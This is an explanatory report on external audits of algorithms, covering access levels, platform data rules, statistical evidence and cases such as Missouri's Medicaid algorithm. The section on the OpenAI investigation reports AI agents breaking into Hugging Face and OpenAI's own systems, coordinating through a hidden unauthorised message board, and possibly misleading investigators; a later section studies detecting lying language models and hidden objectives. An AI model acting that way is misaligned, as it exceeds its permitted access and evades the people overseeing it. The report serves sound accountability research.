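# External Audits of Algorithms: What They Cost, Who Has Reason to Do Them, and Why They Mostly Find Conspicuous Failures

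## What an external audit is and what it has to show

An external audit is a test of a deployed algorithmic system by people outside the organisation that builds or runs it. Such systems rank search results, choose which videos and advertisements people see, set prices, sort job applications and estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The auditors are mostly academics, journalists and campaigning organisations. They usually want to know whether a system treats some people worse than others, misleads its users or makes errors that its owner has not admitted. The method predates these systems. According to Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field, government economists developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing.

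### Outsiders, insiders and contractors

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. A company's own staff can meet that definition if they work apart from the engineers who built the system. The paper classes auditors as internal if they have a contract with the auditee, the organisation whose system is being tested, and external if they have none. A hired consultancy is therefore internal, as are the "independent auditors" that large platforms must engage under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

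The contract can determine who gets to read an audit's results. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit that their organisation, Eticas, did under contract for a Latin American country's child-welfare model. The model had scored 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas concluded that in practice it detected poverty, and delivered its report in March 2020. Nobody released the report, and the finding became public only in 2026, when Eticas described the case without naming the country. But trusted contractors may see documents and some of a system's internals, while external researchers mostly see only its outputs, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*.

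Not everyone uses the words this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the company hires them and "third-party" if it does not. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) observes that scrutiny by journalists, non-profits and academics is "not conventionally considered" auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) starts from that convention and reserves the word "audit" for tests with formal access and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. This strict usage has some merit, since a financial auditor inspects the books and an outsider who can only submit test cases cannot certify that a system is sound. But it would exclude much of the work that first exposed algorithmic harms, and many documents that are called audits show less independence than that work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its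 Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components work together in larger systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over half the documents specified no auditor role.

### The steps, in order

An audit begins with a suspicion. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) took theirs from parents in Kyrgyzstan, who feared that YouTube was drawing their children away from Kyrgyz and towards Russian. Auditors then need access to the system, and here they had the same view of YouTube as any user. They also need test inputs. Escher and colleagues entered equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz search terms and set up artificial accounts that watched a run of Kyrgyz cartoons, as a child might. Each input and its recorded output make up one query. The outputs contained 10,741 different videos, and research assistants in Bishkek, the capital, labelled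 the languages in every one.

To show from the labelled videos that something is wrong, an auditor needs a baseline (the standard against which to compare the system's behaviour) and a metric (the quantity to calculate). Here one baseline was a new account that had not yet shown any interests, and the metric was the share of recommendations in each language. Surprisingly, an account that had watched Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new one. The last step is to report the findings. Escher and colleagues wrote their report partly for the parents, with advice on habits that reduced the share of Russian recommendations, such as sharing a device with a child instead of handing over a separate phone.

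The researchers also repeated the test in Algeria, where they had no local suspicion to start from. YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran there, rather than videos in French, and they could not interpret this without knowing what Algerians were worried about.

The result of an audit can depend on the choice of metric. COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate, the share of people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend, was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, each side could support its claim from the same data. Such disputes recur because a system cannot, in general, satisfy all the common definitions of fairness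 at once. Mathematicians have since proved this, and Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) cite several of the proofs in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*.

### Ways of collecting the evidence

Harpenau and colleagues and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) list much the same methods. One is code review, in which the auditor reads the program itself. This reveals what its designers meant it to do but seldom what it does to people. Published code can also be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the roughly 615,000 lines that the social network X has released and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. They could see, for example, that the code marks down posts from accounts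 a user does not follow, by a default factor of 0.75, but not whether X uses that value.

Scraping means running a program that collects whatever a site displays. It gathers a lot of material, but a small change of layout can break the program. A sock puppet is an artificial account that an auditor runs to see what a system shows to a certain kind of user. The auditor controls the account's traits, but the account only imitates a person. Crowdsourced collection records what real people see, often through a browser extension. Their experience is genuine, but any difference between two users may have many causes. User surveys ask people what they have come across. Because memory is unreliable and people shade their answers, surveys are better for raising suspicions than for confirming them. In a user-driven audit, ordinary users start the investigation and carry it out themselves.

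### One case and many

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the kind of claim. For example, an imaginary hospital group uses a filter that either rejects job applications or passes them to a recruiter. A nurse with twelve years on the wards applies for a nursing post and is automatically rejected on the grounds that she has no nursing experience. She posts the rejection message online next to her CV.

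This is a salient failure, meaning one that a single example can show, a single sentence can describe, and most people immediately see as wrong. The claim is that "this system did X", so one case is enough to establish it, and the hospital group can dispute only whether the message is genuine. One case doesn't establish prevalence, the share of all decisions in which the failure occurs. The nurse would have the same screenshot whether the filter made this mistake with one applicant in five or one in a million.

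Now suppose somebody suspects that the filter rejects women more often than men. The claim is now about a broad pattern, that the system does X more often to group A than to group B, and no single case can reveal it. One rejected woman is no evidence for it, because the filter rejects men too. A count of rejections is not evidence either without the denominator, which is the number of applicants in each group. Say the filter turned down 60 women and 40 men in one month. If 300 women and 100 men applied, it rejected 20 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, so men were rejected at twice the rate. An outsider who hears only from people with a grievance does not know how many applied.

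Suppose instead that over a whole year the filter rejects 1,200 of 3,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, or 40 per cent against 30. Women are then a third more likely to be rejected. Yet 60 per cent of women get through against 70 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The hospital group also says that more women applied for posts in intensive care, where the filter rejects most applicants of either sex. If that is true, comparing women and men in general is misleading, and the auditor needs a better baseline.

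One way to get it is to make up the applicants. The auditor writes 500 CVs and sends each one twice, changing nothing but the first name. In 460 pairs the filter treats both versions alike. In 30 it rejects only the woman, and in 10 only the man. The net difference is 20 in 500, or four percentage points, and if the name made no difference to which version lost, so lopsided a split would come up about twice in a thousand tries. Any one of those 40 unequal pairs would make a good screenshot. Ten of them, though, would support the opposite story, and only the full count gives the direction and the size. (How many pairs are enough depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists.)

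Real audits have rested on both sorts of evidence. Bandy describes a 2013 study by Safiya Noble that used one screenshot of a Google search for "black girls", in which five of the top ten results were sexualised, to expose a serious problem. In the same year Latanya Sweeney ran 2,184 searches for people's names to show that advertisements suggesting an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people, a pattern that one advertisement beside one name could not have shown. Bandy reasonably counts small scale as a strength in cases like Noble's, because a page of search results, unlike a single rejected application, may reach everybody who types the same words, so one query can document something that happens to many people.

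### What auditors have looked at

Bandy's review was the first systematic count of this work, but it is now dated because its search was done in 2020. Bandy began with 506 records from a database of academic papers, added 36 from other sources and kept 62 studies of public algorithmic systems. One appeared in 2012 and 22 in 2019. Of the 62 studies, 29 examined distortion, which includes partisan search results, misinformation and anything else that obscures an underlying reality. Another 21 examined discrimination, seven examined misjudgement (wrong predictions or classifications) and five examined exploitation (the improper use of personal data or of other people's content).

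Academic auditors have studied more than conspicuous failures. Many of the studies in Bandy's review measured patterns over large numbers of queries, and some found little to report. For example, auditors rarely found the echo chambers that critics of personalised search and news feeds had feared. But Bandy left out journalism and books, so it is impossible to tell from the review what share of publicly known failures were first exposed by a screenshot.

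*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) extended the count to the end of 2024 and found 176 studies. It covers only platforms that anyone can use. Its categories differ slightly from Bandy's, and some studies used more than one method.

| Method | Bandy: 62 studies | Urman and colleagues: 176 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping without a simulated user | 30 | 87 |
| Scraping with a simulated user (mostly sock puppets) | 12 | 48 |
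| Crowdsourced collection | 16 | 32 |
| Using the platform's own functions, such as its advertising tools | 3 | 10 |
| Code review | 4 | 1 |
| Experiments by the platform itself | no such category | 3 |

Bandy also identified gaps in the research. Google was the subject of 30 studies and Facebook of eight, while Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn had received little attention. Few auditors had examined discrimination against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as Black women. Hardly anyone had repeated an earlier audit, although companies often change their systems and findings become outdated. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, still lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the field's limitations.

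Bandy concluded from the 62 studies that a successful audit has four ingredients: a public-facing system, a problematic behaviour the auditor already suspects, a compelling baseline and a metric. Bandy warns that an auditor who tries enough metrics can almost always find one that suggests unfairness, and that a company can find one that suggests fairness. Escher and colleagues argue that researchers who must suspect a bias before they test for it will miss the ones they did not think of. For example, an auditor who changes only the first name on a CV will not learn how the filter treats applicants with foreign diplomas.

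So it matters whose suspicions get tested. Of the 176 studies that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 100 included data from the United States, and Germany came next with 24. Three quarters dealt with content in English, five studies with Mandarin Chinese and none with Hindi. Google Search was audited in 67 studies and YouTube in 31, but TikTok in only five and Instagram in two. Where the researchers work explains part of the imbalance between countries, since 96 of the studies had an author at a US institution. It does not explain all of it, because researchers in Switzerland contributed to 15 studies and none of them was about Switzerland. Unequal access cannot explain the imbalance either, since researchers anywhere can send queries to Google.

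Systems that make decisions about people get even less scrutiny outside rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years, while Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. The count comes from Eticas, which sells audits and so has an interest in pointing to the gap, and its staff may have missed some audits. But the count also includes work by hired contractors and some light assessments, so a count of external audits alone would be smaller.

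## Access: what auditors may see, and what can replace it

The company that runs a system usually decides how much of it an outsider sees. Auditors distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they send inputs and see only the outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some internal scores. With white-box access, they see all the numbers the system learned in training and every intermediate result it computes.

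### What each level can settle

With the imaginary hospital group's filter, black-box access is enough to confirm what happened to the nurse, and to compare women with men if the auditor can submit plenty of made-up CVs. But in the test with 500 pairs of CVs, the filter made the same decision on both versions in 460 pairs, and the auditor learned nothing from those about the direction of any bias. If the filter gives each application a score between 0 and 1 and rejects everything below 0.5, a grey-box auditor might see that the woman's version scored slightly lower in 400 of those 460 pairs. The difference would be too small to change those decisions, but it would count against any woman close to the cutoff.

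White-box access helps most with questions about causes. The auditor can trace which parts of a CV moved the score, search for inputs that make the filter fail, and check whether a career break works as a stand-in for the applicant's sex. But white-box access doesn't show how often the filter wrongly rejects nurses. That rate depends on who applies, which only the hospital group's records show, so a year of application logs would be more useful for estimating it than a perfect copy of the filter.

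Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to see training processes and governance records as well as the model, and to interview staff. Their proposal covers companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. They argue that an outsider who has only the public product and the published documents can't tell exactly what conditions a company ran its own tests under, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. They sort audits into four "assurance levels". The first matches the best current practice, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

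Some direct evidence suggests that access to a model's internals matters. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights (the learned numbers) and training data found the objective, and the team that could only send queries did not. One exercise with one planted objective can't show how often this would happen, and a hidden objective is hard to find for anyone who sees only behaviour.

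### Why companies refuse, and what auditors answer

According to Goyal and colleagues, companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and people's private information. They also worry about copying. Outsiders have worked out characteristics of commercial models from their answers alone, extracted training data, and trained cheaper models to imitate stronger ones. Any paying customer can attempt all of this, so the risk of copying is a weak reason to give an auditor less access than a customer gets. It is a much better reason to keep the model's weights on the company's premises, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the product itself.

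Auditors reply that other industries have dealt with the same problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely reveal secrets, under tightly controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. For AI, they suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material, but the audit would be weaker because the auditor would have to trust the summary.

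The large online platforms have put more weight on privacy. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who followed the dispute over the EU's rules on researcher access. The platforms claimed that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them negligently. Weller answered that the same companies regularly sell these data to paying customers. That is a fair criticism of the companies' motives, but it doesn't reduce the privacy risk to users.

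### Platform data, given and taken away

Researchers who study social media used to depend on data that the platforms chose to share. Much of it came through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program request data in bulk. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academic researchers in 2023. The next year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on its platforms. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, describes a growing mismatch since then between the demand for independent evidence and the ways of producing it. Of the options that remain, X's API has high fees and TikTok's research API is "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", according to Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) in *If at first you don’t succeed*.

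These closures hurt some kinds of audit more than others. Anyone with an account can still take a screenshot of a shocking post or an absurd recommendation, but an auditor who wants to know what share of a million posts had the same problem has lost the cheapest way to count them.

A report led by Boutopoulou for a British taskforce on data access examines three substitutes, including scraping and data donation. Scraping is already technically possible without anyone's permission, but it reaches only public material, and researchers are unsure when the law allows it. The report recommends clearer guidance soon and a legal safe harbour later. In data donation, users obtain their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers, who can then see what the platform showed to real people. Current arrangements are fragmented and mostly retrospective. Donors are also volunteers, so a failure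 found in 5 per cent of donated feeds may be more or less common in other users' feeds.

The third substitute is an independent body, set up by law, that could give researchers access to data platforms hold privately. A British act of 2025 allows the government to create a framework for researcher access, but its governance, funding and technical design are still undecided. Boutopoulou argues for developing all three substitutes together because each reaches different data. This seems right, since donated feeds, for example, can't show which posts a platform's moderators reviewed and left up.

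### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of minors. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Article 40 would not cover the hospital group's filter, however many people it turned away, because a hospital group is not a platform.

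Researchers can request data from platforms by two routes. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the platform for data that are already public. Platforms differ widely in how they handle these applications, according to Weller, and dispute what counts as public. Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator for data that the platform has not made public, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must answer with data. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most decisions fall to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

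Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must explain why they need the data they request, and for how long, study systemic risk in the EU or the measures against it, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Journalists and campaigning organisations will mostly fail the first criterion unless they work with a university.

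The scope of access is generous on paper. Examples in the Commission's detailed rules include users' engagement histories, internal documents, records of changes to moderation, and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a platform shows two versions of a feature to different users and compares what they do. The results could settle questions about cause and effect that outsiders can barely investigate.

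But neither the Act nor the detailed rules define "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) analysed ten submissions to the Commission's consultation, covering 15 of the designated services, and showed how companies tried to use this gap. Amazon and Booking.com argued that the word should mean only quantitative raw datasets. Under that definition, a researcher could learn how many posts a platform had removed but would not see the guidelines its moderators had followed. X objected to handing over raw data, and Meta insisted that nobody should have to create data they did not already collect.

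Goanta and Iamnitchi's team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They applied for access on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably deliver and for some private material, such as users' reports of content and the internal rules for enforcing community standards. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria.

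Some of the faults were formalities. For instance, the researchers sent proof of their status in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the whole procedure. Other faults were more serious, such as too little justification for the data and time frames requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, and they admit that they applied before the regulators had issued much guidance. They now see an application as a legal procedure that must involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Yet two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, and a group without that experience, or without a legal scholar, would hardly have done better.

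Others fared no better in the first year. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained data, though a Commission official said the process was improving. A month later, the law firm Matheson still expected the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request soon, and noted that researchers who get access can lose it at any time (*Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened, regulators had approved no applications, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's keynote. They put applicants through several rounds of questions before considering approval, and anyone who wanted to compare two platforms had to apply twice.

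Time and practice may fix much of this. A more lasting difficulty is that applicants must show why they need certain data before they know what data exist. Weller told researchers that they would have to imagine what a platform might hold. The Act requires platforms to publish data catalogues to help, but Weller called them superficial. The catalogues Annabell examined vary a lot. Zalando, a clothing retailer, listed A/B tests and moderation documents, while TikTok and Amazon gave tables of mainly quantified metrics. The procedure therefore suits researchers who suspect a specific problem and have a good idea which records would confirm it, but it is a poor fit for those who want to search the data for unsuspected problems.

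### Negotiated access: the OpenAI investigation

Where no law gives outsiders a right of access, they have to negotiate it. The best-documented recent case came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, who was working under contract to METR. The inquiry covered one incident, mostly involving an unreleased model, so it was not an external audit in the usual sense. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of access in unusual detail.

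The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, and could address seven agreed questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the seventh. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. These left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

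Within those limits, the investigators had deep access. They read messages from the hidden board on which the agents had coordinated the attack, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test how the model would behave under different instructions.

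OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. For example, the private version contained more than a hundred passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR states that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR also admits in a footnote that the researchers' worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing decisions. The researchers stand by their findings, but a company that can decide whether to invite investigators again has some influence over them even if it does not pay them.

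The investigators' findings improved as OpenAI gave them more access. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators asked for more, and on their last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Until then, they had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a project stage. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had organised much of the others' work.

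This inquiry left out some questions that METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries, including whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents. OpenAI opened its records on a failure that was already public, but the agreement did not cover how common such failures were. Some OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators could report this but had no data to measure it.

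They needed more from OpenAI than access. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far too much for three people to read in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, for which OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 in free credits and raised the limit on their rate of use tenfold. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found several errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had sometimes misled it.

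### How far data and computing can stand in for access

Goyal and colleagues, who criticise the narrow terms of the OpenAI investigation, think the debate has concentrated too much on access. An auditor also needs data and computing power. If these can make up for missing access, a company that wants to protect its internals could offer more queries instead. The researchers set out to measure how much more data and computing power an auditor needs when access is reduced.

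Their simulated auditor is a "probe", a small neural network that they train to carry out one audit task. They vary the probe's access, data and computing power. At the lowest level of access, it sees only the output. The next level adds the raw score behind the output, and further levels add the hidden layers one at a time, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input. Hidden layers are the sets of intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. Data is the number of queries the probe can use. Computing power is the probe's size, counted in parameters, the numbers it can adjust during training.

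For every combination of the three resources, they trained the probe 64 times with different random starting points and tested it on cases not used in training. They drew lines through the combinations that gave equally good audits. An auditor can trade one resource for another where such a line slopes, but where it runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

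| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

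**Fairness gaps.** In the first task, the probe estimates the gap between the shares of two groups that receive a positive decision from a classifier. In the hospital group's full year, 60 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men received one, so the gap was 0.10. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. An auditor who estimated the hospital group's gap at 0.16 would be off by 0.06.

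With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For a system like the hospital's, with a gap of 0.10, the improvement from extra queries could determine whether an auditor notices the gap. The small benefit of more access makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, and a black-box auditor already sees outputs but not enough of them. With four queries, two for each group, the observed share of positive decisions in a group can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

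**Falsified answers.** The second task supposes that the company secretly runs a different input from the one the auditor sent and returns that answer. The hospital group, for example, could receive a woman's CV and report the filter's decision on a similar man's. In the experiment, the substitute was always a close neighbour of the original input that got the opposite decision with similar confidence, so that the false answer looked plausible.

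Here Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The share of answers the probe classifies correctly is a different measure, because it also depends on how high the suspicion score must be before the auditor objects.

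With outputs alone, the probes scored about 0.50 regardless of their size or number of queries, because a bare "rejected" contains no trace of the CV that produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing, adding the classifier's raw score raised the result by 0.08, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. The total was roughly 0.69, well short of reliable detection, although the average includes probes that had only one query per classifier to learn from. More queries helped up to about 100, but larger probes rarely helped.

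An outside auditor can check fairness with little access only if the company's answers are honest, and the auditor can't tell that from the answers alone. An outsider who can pass for an ordinary customer is safer, since the company doesn't know whose answers to falsify. An auditor with a full copy of the deployed model wouldn't need a probe, because they could run the same query on the copy and compare the answers.

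**Lies.** For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models (versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) and a collection of transcripts labelled as honest or lying. In the training examples, a user asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model had hidden instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

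Most of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts. Goyal and colleagues conclude that data do not fully replace access here. But 0.90 is close to 0.92, so thirty times as many transcripts would be a decent second best for an auditor whom the company will never give access to the model's internals. On Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers entirely. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for another.

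The high scores held only for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested them on three others. In the first, a model denies knowing something because the user has announced a harmful purpose. In the second, such pressure makes it choose a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it contradicts its earlier descriptions of itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second kind of lie it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. More access or more data sometimes made these results worse, perhaps because the probes learned the peculiarities of their training examples. Larger probes helped slightly. A company could therefore grant an auditor everything they asked for and still get a clean report if its model lied in a way the auditor had not prepared for.

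These figures are better for comparing resources than for predicting what a real audit would achieve. In two of the three tasks, the systems were tiny classifiers with five inputs each and artificial data, whereas a hiring filter may process whole CVs. The exchange-rate charts also show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data. This overstates how well the probes would do in practice, because real auditors have no answer key to tell them which attempt was best. But Goyal and colleagues tested only some probe designs, and better methods might get more from the same resources.

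Human auditors can also choose their queries, which the probes in these experiments could not do. In the fairness task, the probes received random members of each group, never matched pairs like the CVs that differ only in the first name, so the small benefit of seeing raw scores in that task may not hold for paired tests. The probes could not use one answer to choose the next query either, and Goyal and colleagues leave that for later work. An auditor who notices that the hospital's filter has rejected a nurse with a career break can send fifty more CVs with breaks of different lengths, while fifty random CVs might not include any career breaks.

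## Test data: how many cases a pattern takes

An auditor with access to a system still needs cases to test it on. Detecting a broad pattern can take from a few hundred cases to several hundred thousand, depending on how many groups the auditor compares, how large the difference between them is, and how rare the failure is. The cases must also resemble those in the system's ordinary use, and collecting more of them does not fix an unrepresentative sample.

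### Where the cases come from

For systems that adapt to their users, sock puppets are usually the cheapest source. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, 2023) points out that sock puppets give auditors the most control and spare them the cost of recruiting people. But auditors tend to build an account's history crudely, for example by making it watch only conspiracy videos, which few people do. This can affect the findings. One sock-puppet audit found that YouTube's recommendations led accounts away from radical content and towards mainstream news. A study of real users found that people with high racial resentment saw more extremist videos, typically because they already subscribed to extremist channels.

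Juneja and colleagues recruited 99 people to install a browser extension. Over nine days it ran 88 searches about the 2020 US presidential election and followed YouTube's automatic recommendations from 45 starting videos. It did this in the participant's own account and in a private window that YouTube could not personalise. The search results hardly differed, but the recommendations differed a lot. An audit using sock puppets would therefore have worked well enough for the searches but poorly for the recommendations.

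Real participants cost more, and the effective sample is smaller than the number of observations. If the extension followed all 45 trails for all 99 people, it collected 4,455 trails, but trails from one account resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per person and r is the correlation between observations from the same person. If r were 0.1, the 4,455 trails would provide about as much information as 825 trails from separate people.

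Relying on volunteers to donate their records can introduce a large bias. If 5 per cent of users have experienced a particular failure, and they are three times as likely as other users to donate their data, about 14 per cent of donors will have experienced it, however many people donate. Paying participants may bring in people with no grievance, though people who will install tracking software for money are not typical either.

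Constructed inputs, like the paired CVs, avoid this problem because the auditor decides what varies, but the auditor has to know what inputs the system takes. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns to get harmful algorithms withdrawn, found that independent auditors often had no realistic and representative data. In Jordan, for example, officials refuse to disclose the "socio-economic indicators" that an algorithm uses to allocate cash assistance, so outsiders can't write a valid test case. Made-up cases can also combine traits that rarely occur together, so a large gap on them may affect few people.

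Sometimes suitable data already exist. Auditors have tested facial analysis software on photographs of parliamentarians and examined mortgage decisions with records that lenders must publish by law. But official portraits are probably easier to classify than ordinary snapshots, so the software may make more errors on snapshots than the audits found.

Many audits also need people to label the cases or the outputs. Juneja and colleagues labelled 890 popular videos that Twitter users had shared in arguments about election fraud. Only 191 were relevant: 101 supported election misinformation, 74 opposed it and 16 were neutral. Labellers make mistakes, and they may define what they are labelling differently from the system's designers. For instance, the hospital group may have built its filter to predict who will stay for two years, while the auditor's labellers judge who is qualified. The filter's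 decisions and the labels would then differ partly because the two groups disagree about what the filter is for.

### The Missouri assessments

In Missouri, outsiders collected realistic data on a large scale. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for help at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing for those who might otherwise need to live in an institution. An assessor fills in a questionnaire with more than 250 questions, and an algorithm turns some of the answers into points. Missouri's current version uses 57 of the questions, and a person needs 18 points to qualify.

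The state published a draft of its new algorithm in December 2018, which most states do not do. Advocates still struggled to judge its effect from the rules alone, according to *Calculated Need*, a report by Upturn, a US non-profit that took part in the audit. Anyone could work out the score for one set of answers, but to estimate how many people would lose their care, the auditors needed answers from many of the people receiving it. A coalition of legal aid organisations and outside researchers therefore had home-care nurses fill out assessments, which it used to estimate the effect on 1,200 patients, as Johnson and colleagues describe. The audit found that the draft would disqualify as many as 66 per cent of the people then eligible.

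If that figure rests on all 1,200 assessments, the margin of sampling error is only about three percentage points either way. Bias is a greater concern, because nurses who helped legal aid organisations may have had patients with unusual needs, or scored them differently from the state's own assessors. The state still took the finding seriously and, because it had not intended to cut off so many people, revised the draft. It also hired a consultancy, Mercer, which found that version 2.2 would disqualify 19 per cent. Mercer's figure does not contradict the outsiders' 66 per cent, because it is for a later version.

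*Comments on Medicaid administration technology*, which Paul and Weil wrote for Upturn before the final version took effect, reports that Missouri paused the roll-out in 2021. It contrasts Missouri with Arkansas, which introduced a home care algorithm without outside input and cut people's care until Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. Missouri's version 2.3 took full effect in October 2024. The state did not audit it but estimated that 8 to 9 per cent of the people then eligible would lose eligibility. According to KBIA (2024), a Missouri public radio station, a state spokesperson said that nearly 8,000 people could lose home care over the following year.

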